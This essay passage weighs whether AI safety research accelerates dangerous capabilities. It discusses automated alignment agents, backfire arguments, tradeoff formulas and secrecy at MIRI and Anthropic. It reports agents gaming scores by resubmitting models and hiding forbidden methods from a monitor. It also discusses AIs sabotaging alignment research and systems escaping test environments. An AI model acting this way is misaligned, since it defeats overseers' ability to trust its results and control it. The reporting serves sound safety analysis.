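Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents also did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own, which is a more informative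 result.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the small models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a researcher's, the 900 person-years of parallel work in Soares's model would cost about $7 million instead of $270 million. The study doesn't establish that the hours are equivalent, but it suggests that this kind of parallel work may soon stop being scarce.

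It provides much less evidence about serial work. The agents mostly refined methods people had already published. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used a single known technique. When the researchers removed the initial survey of published work in one run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Two other agents were required to propose more novel methods and did so, but their results in the simulated conversations were mixed. None of this resembles the decades of conceptual work that Soares has in mind.

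### Anthropic's larger claims

Anthropic then ran a test closer to its own work. It gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, the task of making an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer. This version hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

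The winning set contained about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic's summary calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. The paper makes a weaker comparison, that the set is 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those other developers have published for their own models. Neither figure shows that alignment as a whole has become thousands of times more efficient, because Sonnet's task was to improve the same ten behaviours that the researchers measured, and a company's full procedure has to deal with many others. The early model had also already received some alignment training.

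Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden method from the monitor. None of the methods the paper reports as successes came from cheating. The researchers caught the cheating partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and warn that a model more determined to get a high score might hide it better.

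The study has another weakness as evidence about spillover. It rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that made a model better at them. The results therefore show that the agents could improve safety without much loss of capability, but they don't rule out that the same methods also improved capabilities.

The honesty method is meant to fix two of the ten behaviours, deception and hiding uncertainty. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, though in a model with only about two billion parameters. If agents can do the same for the largest models, withholding the honesty method may delay it only by days, and publishing it may add little that a company couldn't have bought for a few hundred dollars of computing.

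### Research that is harder to check

The study worked because a program could score each attempt. Much alignment research offers no such score, and Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks this is one of the main obstacles to automating it. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it:

- Some research aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Capabilities research has many such numbers.
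- Normal science relies on experiments, predictions and sometimes proofs. Much capabilities research and much alignment research is like this.
- Conceptual research has neither, so people can judge it only by thinking it through. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where experts have a poor record of reaching agreement.

He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment, and he wants to use it to make the conceptual part easier to check. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If they succeeded, that would be some evidence that people can use AI to judge work they couldn't judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of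 AI assistance help people find them.

Capabilities researchers also have trouble checking AI work, which gives Carlsmith some comfort. A model that cheats on coding tasks hinders anyone trying to automate AI development, so companies will work hard to fix it. But they can restart a failed training run, whereas a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe might leave no chance to correct it. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that capabilities research can ultimately rely on outside measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong.

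Carlsmith also considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers. They might sabotage alignment research or hold back good ideas. He thinks people may be able to get useful work even from these systems if they can check it thoroughly, but he calls this scary and would first look for another plan.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan can fail even if the AI systems aren't working against anyone. The systems and the people supervising them may miss the same errors, and so become confident that a dangerous model is safe. This is worse than finding no solution, because a developer who knows that alignment has failed can still decide to stop.

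If people have to check the important steps, human time remains scarce. Suppose AI does 95% of a project almost instantly, but people must do the remaining 5% at their usual speed. The project can then go at most 20 times faster, however many AI systems work on it. If the shared errors take people years of thought to notice, the speed-up will be smaller still.

### The same systems speed up capabilities

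An AI system that can propose a method, test it and try again can work toward almost any goal that can be scored. Anthropic has released the software behind its automated researchers so that others can align their own models. Someone could replace its deception tests with mathematics tests and use the software to search for more capable models. The added harm is probably small, because others have already built similar tools. *ReSI* (2026), which uses automated experiments to make models safer, notes that existing self-improving systems mainly get better at coding and research.

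Automation may favour capabilities even if companies want to speed up both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety could be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, expects capabilities to speed up more than alignment for similar reasons. Chen and colleagues worry that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, whereas their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. If so, alignment would improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

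Better alignment can speed up the capabilities loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in automated research. A company that can trust its AIs to do research will give them more of it to do. The honesty method could therefore advance capabilities more by helping a company automate its research than by increasing its sales to law firms.

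How companies divide their computing power may matter more than any single method. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that computing power used for safety isn't available for customers or capabilities research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model whose baseline puts half of computing power into capabilities research and 5% into safety. The model assumes that the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its computing power. Under that assumption, moving a tenth of the capabilities share to safety would double the safety share and slow capabilities research by only about 5%.

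### Should restraint wait?

If AI systems will make safety research much more productive, slowing down later might be better than slowing down now. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet able to overpower humanity. If the world can pause for only a limited time, he thinks it would gain more from pausing then than earlier. This period might be short. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

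But Carlsmith doubts that people have a fixed amount of restraint that they can save for later. Early efforts may make later ones easier, because governments and companies learn how to coordinate and develop ways to check on each other. People who rush toward danger and promise to stop at the last moment may find that they can't, or that they no longer want to. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and they came after its systems had escaped their test environments.

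A company can choose when to pause and give its automated researchers safety work in the meantime, but a researcher who withholds a paper today can't save the time she gains for later. If the paper would only bring every later stage of AI development forward by a few days, withholding it mostly gives people a few more days with today's models. She has a stronger reason to withhold it if it would speed up automated capabilities research, since that would shorten the period when safety researchers could do the most.

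## How can a safety gain be weighed against a faster arrival of dangerous AI?

A safety paper can lower the chance of a catastrophe and also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The first effect is a change in probability and the second is a length of time, so a researcher can't subtract one from the other. People have proposed three ways to score such projects, which don't always give the same project the highest score.

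### Three scoring rules

- Under a zero-spillover rule, the researcher rejects any project that measurably advances general capabilities, however much it helps safety.
- Under a ratio rule, she divides each project's safety progress by the capabilities it adds and picks the highest result.
- Under a net-gain rule, she takes the safety progress and subtracts X times the acceleration, where X is the harm from one unit of acceleration.

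Christiano's two projects show how the rules come apart. The narrow one yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and the broad one yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first two rules pick the narrow project, whose ratio is infinite, but under the net-gain rule the broad one is better unless X is 9 or more:

| Harm from a unit of acceleration (X) | Score of the narrow project | Score of the broad project |
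|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | −2 |

The ratio is misleading because it ignores the size of a project's effects. A project that produced a thousandth of a unit of safety and no capabilities would also have a better ratio than the broad one. The ratio is still useful for deciding whether a project is better than nothing, since the broad project, with a ratio of 10, is worth doing on its own if X is less than 10. It would also be a sensible guide if the field could accept only a fixed amount of acceleration and wanted to get as much safety as possible from it.

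The example assumes that both projects take the same effort. If the narrow project took a tenth as long and there were nine more like it, the researcher could get 10 units of safety with no spillover. Hendrycks thinks there are plenty of such projects, in more than a dozen lines of research. He points out that almost no paper on resisting adversarial attacks has made models more accurate.

Hendrycks also has evidence that general progress in AI won't solve every safety problem. More accurate image models tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar input, but the trend suggests that even a perfectly accurate model would score only about 88% on a measure of this ability, where guessing scores 50%. Christiano expects a lot of safety progress to come from fixing problems that people already have, which usually makes products better. If Hendrycks is right about how many narrow projects are available,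 the three rules will seldom conflict.

A strict rule can also exclude indirect benefits. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, Krueger suggested that MIRI might publish some unusual ideas even if they advanced capabilities. Hardly anyone in machine learning had heard of MIRI, and he thought a hit paper would make the field take AI risk more seriously. Under the net-gain rule, researchers can count that benefit, though those who want to publish a hit paper have a motive to exaggerate it.

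### When one price isn't enough

The net-gain rule assigns acceleration a single weight, X. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) examines a similar tradeoff within an AI company and gives several reasons why a single weight may not be enough. In its model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can invent methods that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or they can persuade the developer to give up more.

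The harm from a capability advance depends on who gets it. Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead of a reckless one. Slowing down would make the careful developer's AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but would raise the risk from its rival's AI. Extra capability may even lead the careful developer to spend more on safety, because each further increase in speed gains it less. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread between companies through new hires, products, conversations and hacking.

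Assigning a fixed amount of risk to each unit of speed gained or lost also works only for small changes. A safety measure might set a developer back as much as a 20% slowdown in all its work would. Judging how bad that is requires a full account of how risk changes with speed, because a second 20% slowdown may do more or less damage than the first.

A safety method helps only if developers use it. A company under pressure from regulators, its staff or the public will adopt whatever satisfies them, which may not be what protects people best. A method that customers want doesn't have this problem. The honesty method might spread to every large company because it makes models easier to sell, while a method that doesn't advance capabilities but slows models down might go unused. Researchers should therefore multiply a project's safety benefit by the chance that developers adopt it, which will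 often favour work with some capabilities spillover.

### A worked example

Percentage points and days are easier to argue about than "units". Suppose a project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by s percentage points and brings dangerous AI forward by d days. Suppose also that a year of delay would lower that chance by r points. If every day of the year is worth the same, then

net gain = s − r·d/365

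and the project breaks even when d = 365·s/r. The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured s or r for any real project.

Take a project with s = 0.05, which means a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It breaks even at about 9 days if r is 2, and at under 2 days if r is 10. The table also shows projects that help ten times less and ten times more:

| Value of a year of delay (r) | Break-even if s = 0.005 | Break-even if s = 0.05 | Break-even if s = 0.5 |
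|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 days | 37 days | 1 year |
| 2 points | 22 hours | 9 days | 3 months |
| 10 points | 4 hours | 2 days | 18 days |

The same formula applies to a whole field. Christiano's guesses imply that all careless safety research over ten years would bring dangerous AI forward by about 11 days. To make up for that, the research would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points if r is 2, or 0.3 percentage points if r is 10. Anyone who thinks a decade of safety research can't achieve a reduction that small has little reason to support it.

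The test is harder to pass if safety researchers advance capabilities as much as full-time capabilities researchers do. The loss is then about 110 days, and the field needs to reduce risk by 0.6 points if r is 2, or by 3 points if r is 10. For RLHF alone, Habryka's estimates imply a loss of at least four to eight weeks. RLHF would then have had to reduce risk by at least 0.15 to 0.3 points if r is 2, or 0.8 to 1.5 points if r is 10.

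A researcher should put the probability-weighted average loss of time into the formula, not the most likely loss. Suppose there is a 95% chance that her paper loses a tenth of a day and a 5% chance that it starts a commercial craze that loses 60 days. The average loss is 3.1 days, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. With s = 0.05, the paper is worth releasing if r is 2 but not if r is 10. If she could rule out the craze, the paper would easily be worth releasing at either value.

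### The value of a year

People disagree widely about d. Guesses for ChatGPT ranged from 1 to 16 weeks, and opinions about how much an average safety researcher contributes to capabilities differ about a hundredfold. The disagreement about r is more fundamental, because people don't agree that it is always above zero.

Under Soares's theory of serial research, r can be fairly high. In the earlier example with 25 years of serial work, losing a year lowers the chance of finishing it in time by 5 percentage points, so r could be as high as 5. Christiano's view that most useful work happens late suggests that r is near zero for losing a year with today's models, as long as the late period stays the same length.

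*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a much larger value for the period in which AI systems take over AI research. In its mathematical model, a month's pause at the start of that period reduces cumulative hazard, the danger added up over time, by 0.117. If cumulative hazard is H, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e⁻ᴴ, so the pause would raise a 50% chance to about 56%. At 6 percentage points a month, a project with s = 0.05 would break even at about six hours of acceleration.

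The value of a month of delay falls as the period goes on. After 15.9 months, a further month does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous to run and new safety knowledge has little future risk left to reduce. If a company moves its research computing power into safety during the pause, the first month saves 0.255 instead of 0.117. A researcher who withholds a paper doesn't move any computing power into safety, so the lower figure fits her case better.

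A related model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows why delay can be harmful. It separates the danger of operating existing systems for another month from the danger of each step to a more powerful one. Waiting gives researchers time to make the next step safer but exposes people to the existing systems for longer. A month of delay has a negative value if operating existing systems accounts for more than about 79% of the hazard when development runs at full speed, or if safety research produces no knowledge. These results follow from the models' assumptions, and neither model measures how fast safety research works.

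People who disagree about the total risk can still agree on how much acceleration a project's safety benefit would justify. In an interview quoted in *Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours notes that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. But suppose they agree that a project removes 0.5% of the total risk and that a year of delay removes 20% of it. Then s and r are both proportional to the total, so for all of them the project breaks even if it brings dangerous AI forward by about 9 days.

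The total probability of losing control of AI does matter when the same choice affects a separate danger. In Wiblin's example, a policy that limits powerful AI to a few companies may make loss of control less likely but also makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50% may accept that danger, but someone who puts it at 0.1% will think the policy creates more risk than it removes.

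### Safety that leads to deployment

So far we have assumed that s is positive. Nathan Barnard, who has blogged about AI risk, argues that safety research can increase the danger even if it doesn't make models more capable, because it may persuade a developer to deploy an unsafe system.

Companies have two selfish reasons to hold back a dangerous system. It won't sell, as in Barnard's example of a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, and the company's leaders don't want to die. But if those leaders ignore most of the harm to everyone else, including future generations, they will accept far more risk than society should.

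Suppose a developer will deploy a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. The chance is now 8%, so the developer does not deploy it. Safety researchers then cut the chance to 4%, and the developer deploys the system. Their work has made the system half as dangerous, but it has also raised the public's risk from zero to 4%.

Barnard's argument depends on nobody else deploying the system at 8% risk. If a less careful company would do so with probability q, the public already faced a risk of 8q%, and the research makes things worse only if q is below 50%. In a race between many companies, q may be high, which would make the argument much weaker.

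His answer also depends on how AI systems fail. If failure is gradual, a system whose goals are closer to what people want does less damage, so every improvement helps. If safety is all-or-nothing, extra research helps only when it might make the difference between a safe system and an unsafe one. It has almost no effect when the problem is nearly solved, or when the problem is so hard that researchers will still be far from a solution.

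Barnard thinks the worst case is one where safety is all-or-nothing and very hard, leaders don't realise this, and weak systems look safe until a jump in ability makes them lethal. In that case, research that fixes the failures of weak systems earns companies money and confidence without making the lethal system any safer. It also removes visible failures that might have served as a warning.

He would still continue safety research while people try to estimate these effects, because a research programme is easier to end than to start. He also expects companies to do much of the commercially useful research themselves, which limits both the good and the harm that an outside researcher can do by joining in.

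### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this worry further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls. Refusing would be kinder, because she would break a few bones now instead of dying later.

Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

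1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument applies to AI because making an AI system safer lets people go on building more powerful ones. It doesn't apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to a more dangerous scalpel.

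An optimist would reject the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment, and that precision gets harder as the target shrinks, whereas causing damage requires none. Even if protective and harmful powers grow at the same rate, a temporary imbalance could allow a disaster.

Other critics would try to limit the damage when a failure comes. The philosophers accept that this can help, and say that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea because they both prevent falls and slow them. But they warn that such measures may make the timing of failure more variable. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure. A failure after 10 years does 100 units of damage. If failure is equally likely after 5 or 15 years, the average wait is still 10 years,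 but the average damage is 125 units.

A safety measure can do more harm than good even if it will probably prevent failure, because it might only postpone the failure until it is worse. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people but prevent a later one that would kill a million. A measure that prevents the early failure is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 99% chance of preventing the later one too.

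But that calculation assumes people stop after the early failure. An AI company, unlike a climber with a broken leg, may fix the fault and carry on. If there is a 50% chance that the later failure still happens after the early one, the safety measure needs only a 49% chance of preventing failure.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this objection. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but it is obviously right to save it if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, and that the net effect must be judged carefully in each case. This is a large concession, because their conclusion now depends on how much people learn from an early disaster.

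The 2026 hack of Hugging Face gives a little evidence on that point. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, improved its safeguards and then resumed. Nobody died, so the incident doesn't show much about how the world would respond to 10,000 deaths, but it is a reason not to assume that a small failure would stop AI capabilities from advancing.

### Problems that leaders can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) makes a narrower argument about which problems to work on. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem remains, but they may well release one with serious illegible problems. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

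Suppose that researchers need 24 months to solve the problems leaders can see and 36 months to solve those they can't. The company deploys after 24 months, a year too early. There are three ways to spend some extra effort:

- Researchers solve the visible problems four months sooner. The company deploys after 20 months, which is 16 months too early.
- Researchers solve the hidden problems four months sooner. The company deploys eight months too early.
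- Researchers make the hidden problems visible. The company waits until month 36, when everything is solved.

This is why Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. It also follows that a helpful project can become harmful once it has drawn attention to a problem, if other problems are still hidden. Researchers should then move on to those.

The visible problems include a model that will help someone build a biological weapon, or that says it wants to exterminate humanity. Dai at first gave no examples of hidden problems, because readers would probably dismiss any that were hard to recognise. That is a fair reason, but without examples the argument is hard to test. One reader worried that the argument would draw talented people away from urgent problems and into pointless speculation.

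Several readers doubted that visible safety problems stop anyone from deploying AI. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Dai replied that his argument would then apply to whichever safety problems do delay deployment. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that such problems exist, although the pauses delayed its training by only days or weeks.

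Another reader distrusted any argument that something should not be improved because people will respond badly. Dai answered that capabilities researchers could use the same defence, since a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it before it is safe. The reader still saw a difference, because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing.

Christiano argues for RLHF on the grounds that people sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can study a hidden one. Dai accepts that this is possible but asks whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on. The reader who distrusted Dai's reasoning worried instead that people often make hidden problems worse while working on visible ones, and gave RLHF as the main example.

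The honesty method's effect on d depends on which kind of dishonesty it addresses. Customers notice when a model invents a source, so a company may delay a product until the model stops. If the method fixes only this problem, the days by which it brings deployment forward belong in d, even if it adds nothing to the model's abilities. The method may instead reveal a hidden goal that customers would not have noticed. If leaders then feel obliged to deal with that goal, they may delay deployment, and d could be negative.

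### Does this reasoning prove too much?

Hendrycks disagrees with people who object to safety work because it could bring dangerous AI closer by making systems look safe. He says their argument would also be a reason to keep the risk of extinction secret, and that no industry gives up safety measures because they might create a false sense of security. He writes that people should be cautious without defeating their own purpose.

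This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a project for any conceivable harm. It works less well against Dai, who wants researchers to choose different safety problems rather than stop. It also doesn't fully answer the climber argument, which gives a reason to treat AI differently from surgery or aviation. Cappelen and colleagues even cite Hendrycks as sharing a related concern, because he has warned that efforts to make AI safer can also increase the risks from more powerful systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika also accept that naive safety work can backfire.

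Hendrycks's reply does show that an argument that safety work will backfire needs to estimate the size of the effect as well as its direction. Barnard's example depends on whether the developer's tolerance for risk falls between 4% and 8%, and Dai's depends on how long companies will wait. Without such numbers, it is just as easy to describe a scenario in which the same project prevents a disaster.

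### Barely better than even

Some people who work on AI risk doubt that anyone can tell whether a safety project will help or harm on balance. 80,000 Hours recorded the interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The interviewer, Wiblin, asked him whether a good safety project was now 60% likely to help, or closer to 51%. Karnofsky put the odds lower still, at "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive number.

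He gave alignment research as an example. A promising method might draw people away from another that would have worked. It might also make developers overconfident, or help a small group use AI to seize power. He was judging effects over billions of years, and thought 60% might be reasonable for someone with a more limited aim. He still considers AI safety a great cause and works on it himself. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded the company, though admitting that his work may do harm doesn't obviously serve that interest.

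A list posted online in June 2026 collects ways in which AI safety efforts could backfire:

- Bad regulation could make things worse or raise the risk of war between great powers.
- Activists could turn people against the cause.
- Preventing an AI takeover could make a takeover by humans more likely, and that might be worse.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make them hostile, or could harm them if they have interests of their own.
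- Weak or misleading research could create false confidence.
- As the field becomes larger and more professional, its members could become less honest.
- Safety work could speed up AI. The list's author says that concern about safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Only the last of these is capability spillover, so a researcher who avoids all spillover still faces the other risks. The list's author assigns them no probabilities and says only that he or she takes them seriously. A reader proposed adding that the future might contain more suffering than happiness, in which case preventing extinction could be a mistake.

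Doubt of this kind greatly reduces a project's expected benefit. Suppose the project with s = 0.05 has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.05 points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 0.001 points, and if r is 2, it breaks even at a speedup of about four hours instead of nine days.

The same doubt applies to delaying AI, which is also an attempt to influence the distant future, so it is a weaker case for doing nothing than it seems. If there is only a 51% chance that a year's delay lowers the risk by 2 points, and a 49% chance that it raises it by 2, the expected value of r falls to 0.04, and the project again breaks even at nine days.

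Someone can also doubt whether any single project will help and still be confident that the field as a whole will. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than that because errors partly cancel out. If 10,000 projects of equal size each had an independent 51% chance of helping and otherwise did harm, the chance that more of them helped than harmed would be about 98%. Real projects share assumptions, so the true figure would be lower.

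*Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* doubts that anyone can weigh the upsides against the downsides precisely enough to say whether a project is good or bad in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". If that is right, putting a figure such as 51% into a formula is a mistake. But it would also be arbitrary to say that withholding the project is better, so this view doesn't support a do-no-harm rule.

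*Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that stopping a technology carries risks too, because society keeps changing even when the technology doesn't. People often overlook these risks and treat inaction as the safe choice when they are unsure. When campaigners delayed nuclear power, demand for electricity kept growing, so countries burned more coal. Stopping AI progress today would not stop people from using existing systems to spread disinformation or replace workers. The essay argues that people have to compare the risks of both choices, but it doesn't claim that progress is always safer.

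Uncertainty gives some reason to prefer reversible choices. Karnofsky is wary of this idea in politics, because a government may use its options badly, but it fits a single researcher better. If she withholds the honesty method now, she can still release it next month, but she can't take it back once others have copied it. She has a reason to wait if she expects to learn something useful in that month, such as whether the method makes models better at automated research.

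## Is it better to do the work and not publish it?

A researcher who keeps the honesty method private can still improve it, test it on her employer's models and show it to people she trusts. Secrecy is therefore the obvious compromise between doing risky work and refusing it, but it helps only if the method stays secret long enough to matter and still reaches the people who need it.

### MIRI's closed research

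MIRI explained its decision to keep most results internal in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), written by Nate Soares. The institute was looking for concepts that would let people think clearly about alignment, a problem nobody could yet state precisely. Soares thought the results might resemble either of two older ideas:

- Interval arithmetic replaces each rounded number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so nobody who only wants speed gains from learning about it.
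- Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning, which can.

Soares thought MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that spreading them might do harm if they were like probability theory. He thought it was very hard to know in advance which they resembled, and that finding out could take a long time, so he favoured delaying publication, perhaps for many years.

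He also had a psychological reason for the new policy: MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't had time to consider. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a slow approval process. The policy let them discuss an idea first and consider its dangers later, before releasing it more widely. Secrecy was supposed to reduce their hesitation, but the only evidence that it did was the researchers' own impressions.

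Soares added that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. He compared them to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned his ideas into equations. He admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems. He also thought the danger of publishing was smaller if powerful AI was close, because MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how people built it.

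The policy had exceptions. A researcher who joined later reported in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that the institute had agreed that the new research agenda could be public. An early response, *On MIRI's new research directions*, called secrecy sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress, but a very bad way to build a field. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the step would at least produce data about its consequences.

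The evidence is discouraging but hard to interpret. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default, and warned that its public work was unrepresentative.

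Ambitious theoretical projects often fail, so secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure. It is also hard to credit the policy with preventing much harm, because ideas that didn't work probably wouldn't have helped anyone build more powerful AI. In a 2026 discussion of *What just happened?*, Ngo praised MIRI for having a plan that "failed gracefully", because it started with theory instead of spending heavily on systems nobody understood. That supports MIRI's choice of topic, and would apply equally if the institute had published everything.

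Thomas Kwa, the insider who judged MIRI too cautious, worked there from September 2022 to September 2023. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he describes a small team that Soares mentored for about one week in six. The team was meant largely to absorb how Soares thought, but Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas because they were too close to insights about capabilities. He thought the team was too unlikely to succeed for sharing them to be worth the risk.

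The others needed Soares's approval to pass on the ideas he did share with them, but they could discuss their own freely with outsiders. It was hard to tell which of their ideas came from his, and they would have had to work that out before talking to an outsider, so they had a strong incentive to say nothing. Kwa thought more access to Soares's ideas would probably have helped. He also blamed the team's inexperience and a shortage of concrete problems, so his year there doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy either.

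MIRI has since become more open. In 2022 a staff member said it was making a general push to share its thinking, because it had become less confident about the best path and hoped for more candid discussion. In a later strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and planned to expand its research team partly to communicate results better. It changed its priorities mainly because it had lost hope of finding a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It didn't claim to have measured the benefits or harms of its years of secrecy.

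### A chatbot that Anthropic kept back

In the spring of 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, a chat assistant much like the one OpenAI released that November, but kept it for safety research rather than releasing it at the time. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it was wary of impressive demonstrations as well as papers.

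Christiano thought this was a reasonable model of good behaviour, especially because Anthropic believed a demonstration would have helped it raise money. He thought people should object to companies deliberately creating hype rather than to safety research that makes a product more useful.

In April 2022 the company published a detailed paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback, and released many of the human comparisons it had collected. Other researchers could study and criticise the technique, but the company hadn't released a chatbot for the public to get excited about.

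Anthropic had hoped not to start a rush of investment, but one began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023. It said that the gap between Claude and the models already available to the public had narrowed.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot helped, but probably not much. Suppose a hit chatbot makes AI progress 5% faster, and that Anthropic could have released one five months before ChatGPT. Holding it back would then have delayed dangerous AI by about a week. The chatbot may also have added to the pressure on rivals even though it was unreleased. Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that before deciding to release ChatGPT, OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

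Anthropic also got several months to study its assistant before it had to compete for customers, but it let OpenAI become the best-known company in the field. Someone who thinks the more careful developer should lead may think that loss outweighs a week of extra time, while someone who distrusts both companies will not.

### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability is a harder case because its results are explanations of how models work, which anyone who builds models can use. The design of H3, for example, drew on research on induction heads from less than a year earlier.

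Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes him asking researchers to keep their work closed if it gives them an understanding of AI that could significantly advance capabilities. The request is narrow but hard to follow. The work on induction heads explained an ability that Transformers already had. To know they should keep it secret, the researchers would have had to foresee that another group would use two toy tests to find what a rival design was missing.

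In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that there was no general answer. They advised researchers to consider how easily each result could advance alignment and how easily it could advance capabilities, and to ask people they trust before releasing anything that worries them.

Conjecture went further and made secrecy its default, so that researchers would have to justify each release and consider its long-term effects beforehand, because they can't undo it afterwards. But under this policy, work can easily stay unpublished without anyone deciding that it should. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a tired researcher who needs special permission to publish may never ask for it.

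By 2025 the large AI companies were publishing a good deal of interpretability research. Anthropic described a way to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer, then released software for applying it to small open models. In December Google DeepMind released new interpretability tools for its open Gemma 3 models. Neither company let the public inspect its leading commercial model in the same way, so outsiders could check the methods but not most of what the companies reported finding in their best models.

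Researchers continued to publish safety work that could also help capabilities research in 2026, including the software behind Anthropic's automated alignment researchers. METR and Redwood published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems.

Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research on generative AI that could help competitors. This kind of secrecy slows rivals but not the company itself. If the honesty method became a trade secret, its owner could still sell a more reliable model and spend the income on a larger one, while other companies' models would be no more honest than before.

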